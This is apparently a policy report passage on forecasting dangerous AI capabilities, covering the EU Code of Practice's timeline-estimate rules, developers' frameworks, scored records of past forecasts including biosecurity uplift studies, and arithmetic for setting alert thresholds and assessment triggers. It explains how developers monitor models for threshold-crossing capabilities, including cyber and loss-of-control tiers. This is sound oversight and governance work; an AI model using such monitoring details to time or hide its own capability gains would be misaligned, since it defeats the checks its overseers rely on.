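Amodei has since spread his estimate over a wider range of dates. In a January 2026 essay he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. In an interview the following month he put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at about 90%, and described one to three years as a hunch, closer to an even bet. These two probabilities are much more informative than his original window, and they imply that he saw a substantial chance of it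 passing without powerful AI. Anthropic's most recent formal statement, its November finding that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research, concerns the speed of progress and not the four properties.

If "early 2027" runs to the end of March, the original prediction has almost four months left. The evidence for the first property is mixed. AI has contributed to some of the most famous proofs in mathematics, but models failed METR's test of designing new AI evaluations. A lenient judge could soon say that Anthropic was right while a strict one says it was clearly wrong. Greenblatt asked for a testable definition to prevent this kind of disagreement.

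### What the European code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed rule on how to state an estimate. The code is voluntary, and companies may show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), it had 29 signatories in February, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

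Signatories with the most capable models divide each serious risk, such as cyberattacks, into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined at least partly by what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code requires each company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The estimated date is when the company first has such a model, which can be well before any release.

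An early draft asked for "best effort estimates". Under the final text, companies may give time ranges or probability distributions, and they must justify their estimates and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. They may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Once a model is on the market, they must also make their best efforts to collect information relevant to the estimated dates.

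The estimate has some effect on what a company must do. Under Measure 4.2, a company must act if a risk is unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become so. It must also leave a safety margin when it judges a risk, and the margin should reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that has repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it expected would therefore have reason to leave a wider margin next time.

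Companies have to review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model and record what they changed and why. After a few years, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Code, should have a series of dated forecasts from each signatory to compare with events. The Code protects companies that revise their forecasts by stating that information about future developments is "subject to change".

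The main weakness is that developers don't have to attach a probability to a range, so a company could arguably comply by writing "between 2027 and 2035". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the Code, improves on this with blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates, the probability of passing the tier within a given number of months, and the assumptions. The forecaster in the opening example would fill in mid-2027, the end of 2028 and the start of 2035, along with a 24% chance of passing the tier within 12 months.

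The definition of the tier matters as much as the form of the estimate. In METR's template, a model reaches the example tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A developer can forecast when that will happen by extending a trend in time horizons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its top cyber tier much like the company's Critical threshold, as unaided attacks on many hardened systems. This definition is closer to the harm that people worry about, but there is no trend to extend, so any estimate of the date depends more on judgement.

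OpenAI could also run out of tiers to estimate dates for. In August it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold in that situation. If it decides that a model has reached Critical, the top cyber tier, it will have to define a higher tier and estimate a date for it, because the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached.

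### What is public

Neither OpenAI nor xAI includes such an estimate in its public framework. OpenAI presents its document as the public summary that the Code calls for. The document describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It gives no dates for reaching these tiers and has no headings about timelines.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has neither dates nor a list of tiers. Much of it follows the Code's wording closely, including a mention of "forecasting of general trends" as a source of information. Where the Code gives three purposes for monitoring models after release, however, xAI gives only two. The missing one is gathering information for timeline estimates.

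This doesn't show that OpenAI or xAI has broken the rules. Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks within five business days of approving them, but they have to publish only a summary, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information. The two companies may have sent the AI Office careful distributions or a single vague sentence, and the public can't tell which. The AI Office has had more power to ask questions since 2 August 2026, when the Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules for these models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

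Pooling the forecasts could make some of this public without exposing any one company's plans. The AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories in February 2026, and the taskforce discussed pooled, anonymised forecasts in March. Rivals could learn a lot about a company's unreleased models from its estimate of when it will pass the next tier, so the company has good reason to keep the figure from them. Pooled forecasts would still be useful to governments, which mostly need to know when the first company will get there.

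The AI Office would find it hard to combine companies' forecasts anonymously. Companies define their own tiers, so one may be forecasting a model that helps novices while another forecasts one that replaces experts. The AI Office would have to ask them all about the same capability. Anonymity would also offer little protection, because only a handful of companies are near the frontier and rivals could probably guess who had answered "within three months". Even with a common question, averaging the companies' dates would hide the earliest one. It would be more useful to estimate the chance that at least one company reaches the tier by a given date, but the AI Office would then need to know how far the companies' progress depends on the same causes.

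The AI Office has shown no public sign of taking the idea further. CADE's summary of the 17 July meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, doesn't mention forecasts. The participants discussed copyright, how to learn from the way people use released models, and when a company may go ahead because a competitor has deployed something potentially unsafe.

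### Why a company might prefer a date or a range

A single date can be useful inside a company even if it isn't the company's median estimate. Teams that build training systems, security and products can work towards September 2026, but not towards a distribution with a long tail. Heaven reports that OpenAI made the automated researcher its "North Star" and brought together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability to pursue that goal.

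Dates also help to raise money. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that OpenAI announced its research goals alongside a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power. The company had also just finished a restructuring that, according to Shah, opened new ways to raise capital. An automated researcher in 2028 is a much better reason to pay for data centres now than one that might arrive sometime in the next twenty years. OpenAI therefore had an incentive to name an early date, but that isn't evidence that Altman and Pachocki didn't believe it. OpenAI later said it had met the first goal on schedule.

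Anthropic's estimated window supported the policy requests in the same submission, which asked for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Both requests are more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away. An honest company that believed the estimate would have said the same, so a political motive alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincere. But it is a reason to check whether the company gives the same estimate to audiences from which it wants something else.

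OpenAI says it publishes its progress to inform the public, encourage other companies to disclose their own figures, and help develop common ways of measuring it. It also thinks the law should require companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. This would help governments and competitors coordinate, because they can't agree to slow down at a certain point without knowing roughly how close each company is. A range is often more useful for coordination than a single date, since others need to know how early such AI might arrive.

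Lawyers tend to push for vaguer statements. If a company publicly predicts that its model will be able to attack critical infrastructure by a given month, a plaintiff can more easily argue later that the company foresaw the harm. If the capability arrives later than predicted, investors may complain that the company misled them. US securities law protects many forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but the statutory protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a company preparing to list its shares has a particular reason to be careful. In 2025, Anthropic gave the White House a window of a few months, but its first forecast to investors the next year, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research, included neither a date nor a probability.

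## How the estimates have compared with what happened

Enough forecasts about AI have now reached their target dates that they can be compared with what happened. It is easy to check whether a single forecast was close, but judging whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable requires a scoring rule and many resolved questions. Few questions about dangerous capabilities have been resolved so far.

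### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it didn't happen, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to score below 0.25 to add anything. The Forecasting Research Institute now reports a version called the Brier Index, which Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes as a scale from 0 to 100%, with perfect foresight at 100% and constant guesses of 50% at 50%. The new scale leaves the rankings unchanged.

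The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to shade their answers. If someone believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is uncertainty the forecaster can't avoid. The term (*p* − *q*)² is a penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 30% should expect to score 0.21 by saying 30%, and 0.25 by saying 10% or 50%.

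A common check on forecasts of dates and quantities is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. About eight in ten of a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true value. A small sample shows little, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten such intervals could easily be right on anywhere from six to ten of them. Coverage also ignores width. A forecaster could reach 80% by making eight of ten intervals extremely wide and the other two extremely narrow, so more elaborate scoring rules penalise wide intervals as well as missed outcomes.

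A date given without a probability can't be used to test calibration. If a company says "2028" and the capability arrives in 2029, the date was wrong, but nobody can tell whether the company was overconfident, because it never said how confident it was. Twenty such dates would show whether its estimates tend to be early or late, but they would test its calibration only if it had said what the dates meant. If each was a median, for example, about half of the events should have happened by their dates. OpenAI says it met its target of a research intern by September 2026, but this is not evidence about its calibration, because it didn't say how likely it thought it was to meet the target.

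### The AI Digest survey

The best public test of forecasts one year ahead comes from the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, answering between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. For each quantity, between 111 and 149 of them also gave an optional 80% interval. Epoch AI compared the answers with the outcomes.

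| Question | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
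| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact. The SWE-bench forecast was somewhat too high, as was the AI Futures Project's in *AI 2027*. Epoch AI considered the OSWorld forecast fairly close too, but it later corrected the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which makes the median forecast almost 13 points too low. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low.

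Respondents' written reasons help explain the Cybench error. Some wrote about how hard the problems were instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected developers to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests looks dangerous and invites scrutiny. The survey also understated the best score so far, giving it as 35% when the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

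The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. On 20 December, about three weeks into the seven-week survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from 2%. The median forecast of those who had already answered was below 24%, so o3 had beaten their forecast for the end of 2025 before the year began. The median of those who answered afterwards was too high. About a third of the respondents on the survey's leaderboard had answered before the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The near-perfect forecast of 40% therefore came from combining a group whose median was too low with one whose median was too high, and a different mix of early and late answers would have changed it.

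Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, close to what perfect calibration would produce. For revenue and public concern, the figure was 65%. These figures are limited evidence of calibration because the survey's 906 intervals were tested against only seven outcomes. All the intervals on one question are checked against the same outcome, so a single surprise can make many people miss at once. The benchmark outcomes also move together, because one better model tends to raise all five scores.

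The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the starting value shown to respondents used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, 1.4 times what respondents saw. Underestimating growth contributed about equally, by another factor of 1.4. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, while actual growth from the corrected start was nearly 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting more than three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did.

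The organisers recruited mostly through the social network X and the AI Digest's newsletter, and the respondents were not typical of the public or of experts. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Despite their high expectations of AI's abilities, the respondents underestimated its revenue by almost half.

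### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey questions most relevant to dangerous capabilities were about OpenAI's risk ratings. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, before accounting for safeguards. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
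| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Not settled | None |

The average score over the three settled questions is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by saying 50% every time. This is little evidence that the forecasters knew nothing. If their probabilities had been exactly right and the three events independent, the probability of all three happening would have been 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65, or about 12%. If each event had been a coin flip, it would have been 12.5%, so the outcome gives almost no reason to prefer one set of probabilities to the other. Across all eight possible combinations of results, even if the forecasters' probabilities were exactly right, they would have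 scored worse than constant 50% guesses about 40% of the time.

The average also depends heavily on how the organisers settled one question. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its framework with one that dropped persuasion as a tracked category and handled biological and chemical risk differently. In May, Binksmith and colleagues said that the persuasion and CBRN questions would therefore count as ambiguous. They later settled the CBRN question as yes and left persuasion unsettled. If they had kept to the May plan, the average over the other two questions would have been 0.14, a respectable score. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category, the average over four questions would have been 0.23 with an unchanged persuasion rating and 0.28 with a higher one.

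The CBRN error matters because this rating calls for the strongest protections against biological misuse. Under OpenAI's definition, a model could qualify as High either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving people with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a known kind of weapon. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But respondents underestimated how soon a model would meet the second condition, which Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 did.

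In early 2025, about a month after the survey closed, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast that one blogger wrote later that year from the developers' published tests, gave late 2025 as the median date for this kind of help. This was much easier to forecast by then, but still uncertain. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

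That statement also shows how hard the result is to interpret. OpenAI decides whether to rate a model High, so a forecaster has to predict what the model can do, how cautious OpenAI will be about the evidence, and whether the category will still exist. Probabilities for the same CBRN question varied widely because of news, doubts about how the question would be resolved, or both. *AI and Biological Risk* quotes a forecasting platform at 65%, while Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025* has shown 10%.

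### Forecasts from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a comparison over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, debated them with one another, and could then revise them. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposed views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future well had distinctive views on the far future. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions.

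On AI, both groups had been much too slow. The institute reports the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
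| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these had been yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' probabilities would have an average Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Guessing 50% every time would score 0.25. The conversion is rough, but the errors are far larger than any on the benchmark questions in the AI Digest survey. Three-year forecasts are harder than one-year forecasts, and few people in the summer of 2022 foresaw how fast developers would increase their spending on AI.

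The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines removed.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the gap between the best and worst groups, 0.18 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. On AI, however, the experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters', though still too low.

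Two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, were harder to beat. Individual participants did not beat either. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored the simple rules, since many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a developer that asks one eminent adviser when a capability will arrive should probably also extend the current trend, and should prefer the median of a group's forecasts to the adviser's.

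In the tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions showed no relationship to their estimates of long-term risk. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A good record over one to three years is therefore little help in deciding whose view of 2035 to trust. The next tournament questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then agree that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

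### The virology test and the laboratory trial

One of forecasters' largest errors was about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under 13 scenarios for what AI could do. They also predicted when AI would reach the capabilities in those scenarios.

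In one scenario, AI matches the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, a few months after the survey. On questions that the test's designers had matched to each expert's specialty, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

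Much of the error of more than five years probably arose because respondents didn't know how capable models already were. If a capability appeared within months of a survey, models must have been close to having it when people answered. Better information about existing models would have reduced the error more than better reasoning about trends.

The error also affected the risk estimates. The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The lower figure made sense for someone who thought AI would not do so until after 2030. Once o3 had done so, the experts' answers implied a risk five times as high. They also thought safeguards could undo most of an increase. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, they put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders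 and developers kept their models closed and hard to misuse.

Making a weapon takes more than knowledge, and forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices with the practical work. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

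Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for predictions before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to be sure. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. Their forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 people, and only four succeeded. They may have been less wrong about the proportional uplift. Their medians implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. There were only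 nine successes in all, too few to rule out the predicted uplift. People with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though most of those differences could be due to chance.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% with only the internet. AI mastered the written test years earlier than forecasters expected, but that same year it helped less with lab work than they expected.

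After learning the laboratory results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected that if the trial were repeated, 7% of novices using AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are cautious given how much models have improved since mid-2025, and repeating the trial with current models would quickly test them.

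### Ajeya Cotra's corrections

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, publishes her predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence and publicly reviews them later. She finished third in the AI Digest survey and reviewed her answers on the blog in January 2026. Her forecasts had been somewhat too high on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. She then predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

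By early March she considered this much too low. METR had estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The interval around that estimate was very wide, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she attributed the error to her choice of which past period's trend to extrapolate. She had started from a horizon of about five hours.

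| Trend extended | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Her rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 3.9 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She had used the rule of thumb and added a little in case progress had sped up. The faster rates were already available when she made the forecast, and she concluded that extending the trend from the previous year would have worked better than extending the trend from the previous seven years. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

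The longest horizon reported since then is about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra. If no longer one is reported by the end of December, her January median will have been too low, but the outcome will be near the upper edge of her original range. The March correction will then have been too large. Her January median for the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by November.

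Cotra had also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five with about a 20% chance. She scored them in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly managed two of the five likelier tasks: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. It seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video, and she could not tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Among the five less likely tasks, AI was far from being able to plan a wedding, and only writing a publishable mathematics paper was in dispute. AI had produced the results, but critics doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper itself.

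Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. If her probabilities were well calibrated, AI would complete about four of the tasks she considered more likely and one of the others by the end of December, and the August tally was roughly on course for that. Her probabilities can be well calibrated even if milestones arrive early, because they were for completion by a deadline, which includes any earlier date. She points out that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which favours AI. She kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, although other forecasters had told her in January that it seemed high.

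### Are benchmarks easier to forecast than effects?

Epoch AI interprets the 2025 survey as showing that people forecast benchmarks well and real-world effects less well. A plausible reason is that benchmarks have a fixed scale and a history of scores to extrapolate from, while data on misuse or public opinion are thin. Real-world effects also depend on what companies, customers and governments do.

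The other evidence supports only part of that reading. The tournament's worst errors about AI involved benchmarks, as did the error about the virology test and the Forecasting Research Institute expert panel's error about a programming test. People who follow AI closely seem able to forecast a familiar benchmark one year ahead, but experts in other fields, and anyone forecasting three or more years ahead, have usually underestimated progress.

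Forecasts of AI's effects have erred in both directions. Forecasters underestimated revenue and OpenAI's biological risk rating, and overestimated public concern and how much AI would help in the laboratory. A company can reasonably move an outside forecast of a test score to an earlier date, but it has no similar reason to move every forecast of harm earlier, and would do better to widen the intervals on those forecasts.

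*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. That fits the record of *AI 2027*. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that actual progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace the scenario described. But leaders' forecasts are the vaguest, and a reviewer has to decide which of their remarks count as predictions.

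All of these records have a selection problem. Forecasters who volunteer for a survey about AI are unlike the people who will decide what to do about it, and organisers choose questions they expect to be interesting. In the AI Digest survey, some of the organisers' colleagues at the AI Futures Project also competed, and did well. Eli Lifland kept his name off the public leaderboard because he was in charge of settling the questions and had chosen the scoring method.

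A second AI Digest survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, covers the current year. The organisers do not appear to have published interim results. This time they also asked about uplift. The simulation models depend on uplift more than on any other quantity, but there are still hardly any past forecasts of it to score.

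## Deciding when to act on an uncertain date

A developer has to start building protections before anyone knows which forecasts were right. It can wait for a warning in its test results, or choose a date and work towards it. Either way, it needs to know how fast its models are improving and how long the protections will take to build.

### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

A developer that tests its models only occasionally could find one safely below a capability threshold at one assessment and its successor well above it at the next. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, guards against this with alert thresholds, which are evaluation results set below the capability threshold. A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. The gap between the two thresholds is called the safety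 buffer. Google may also consider expert opinion and other evidence when it sets an alert threshold.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of stronger protections. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the capability threshold still distant, it may move the alert instead. That makes sense when the alert has gone off too early, but a company trying to avoid inconvenient work would do the same. Outsiders would struggle to tell which reason applied because the framework gives no figures for any alert or buffer.

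Faster progress shortens the time a buffer provides. If that time becomes too short, Google "may run early warning evaluations more frequently or adjust alert thresholds", but it does not commit to doing either.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which differ from alerts. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, a tracked level is itself a capability threshold, whereas an alert only signals that a more serious threshold may be near. A model that reaches a tracked level could contribute to significant but not severe harm, and Google has to assess and reduce that risk. The reviewer welcomes the tracked levels but criticises Google for relying on internal judgement and for not specifying when it would consult outside experts.

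### What prompts a new assessment

An alert is useful only if someone runs the test in time. Developers have different rules for when to run it, as METR found when it compared their safety frameworks in December 2025.

| Developer | What prompts an assessment | Effect of faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Google (April 2026) | First outside release of a new frontier model, or a later version with materially greater capability | Google may test more often |
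| Anthropic (May 2025, since replaced) | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | The compute trigger comes sooner, the six-month one doesn't |
| OpenAI (since April 2025) | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold | More releases bring more tests |
| Naver, a South Korean internet company | Three months, or a sixfold rise in performance | Almost none in practice |

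Anthropic used the six-month trigger for improvements made after the initial training, such as better prompts and tools, because it had no good way to measure their effect. The fourfold compute trigger came first only if effective compute was growing faster than 16-fold a year. Naver's rule has the same form, with triggers at three months and at a sixfold increase in performance, but performance would have to grow almost 1,300-fold a year for the sixfold trigger to come first.

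Anthropic's old policy also required evaluators to forecast informally how much better a model would do on the same tests by the next round of assessment. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold growth before stronger protections were in place. Anthropic's early checkpoint for automated AI research, which worked much like an alert threshold, was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The company aimed to have its next level of security ready or nearly ready by the time a model reached that checkpoint.

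OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. These scores concern the model's present capabilities, whereas Google's alerts cover the months before the next assessment. OpenAI uses forecasts to look ahead. It starts work on safeguards once a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", and it tests a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI does not say what probability counts as "likely".

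Developers may get little warning, as OpenAI did with Astra. In August it paused some of its work on the model after only a few days of tests. OpenAI reported that eleven days later, many of those jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to safer systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first to do so. A warning some months earlier would have let the company do part of that engineering without pausing any work.

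By November, OpenAI was describing its protections by stage of development. *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against large-scale misuse after release. OpenAI still has to judge how early to start building each protection.

### Where to set the alert

For a capability that grows exponentially, simple arithmetic gives the right alert threshold. Let *T* be the capability threshold, *A* the alert threshold and *d* the doubling time in days. A capability that starts at *A* reaches *A* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days.

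The hardest case is a model that scores just below the alert. Nobody reacts until the next assessment, and only then does work on the protections begin. The capability must not pass *T* before that work is finished, so *t* has to include both the time to the next assessment and the time needed to prepare protections:

*A* = *T* / 2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose that a developer sets a capability threshold at a time horizon of 100 hours and assesses its models every 180 days. The table compares a doubling time of 210 days, close to METR's original estimate, with one of 105 days, close to recent estimates.

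| What *t* includes | Alert if *d* is 210 days | Alert if *d* is 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days to the next assessment | 55 hours | 30 hours |
| The same, plus 90 days to prepare protections | 41 hours | 17 hours |

With the faster growth and the preparation time included, the alert threshold is a sixth of the capability threshold. Google's glossary describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than capability thresholds, which would be far too late in this example.

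If the developer sets its alert at 41 hours and the doubling time then falls from 210 days to 105, the time from alert to threshold falls from 270 days to 135. A model that just missed the alert would have a successor at about 135 hours by the next assessment, well past the threshold. The developer could respond with either of the two remedies that Google allows itself. It could lower the alert to 17 hours, or it could keep the alert at 41 hours and assess its models every 45 days, because 45 days plus 90 days of preparation comes to 135 days.

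How much preparation time to include depends on the protection. If Google's assessment before a release shows that a model has reached a threshold for misuse, the company can hold the release until its safeguards against misuse are ready. Holding the release doesn't prevent theft, because thieves could steal the model as soon as it exists. Security therefore needs the full preparation time, while safeguards against misuse can sometimes be given less if the company will accept a delay.

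The formula also assumes that the developer can measure the capability accurately and that it grows smoothly. METR's intervals for single models typically extend a factor of two in each direction. To allow for a true horizon twice as long as the measured one, the developer must halve the alert, which has the same effect as adding one doubling time to *t*. In the fastest case in the table, that lowers the alert from 17 hours to about 8.

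Jumps between models are harder to allow for. By one estimate, Claude Mythos Preview raised the time horizon by almost three doublings. Three full doublings would take a developer from a 16-hour model, just under the lowest alert in the table, to a 128-hour model in a single release. The alert would have to be set at 12.5 hours or less to give warning of such a jump, even if protections were ready and assessments were continuous.

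A low alert has one practical advantage, because an alert set above the range of the test gives no warning. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its suite could just about detect a model near 17 hours but could not tell a 41-hour model from a 55-hour one.

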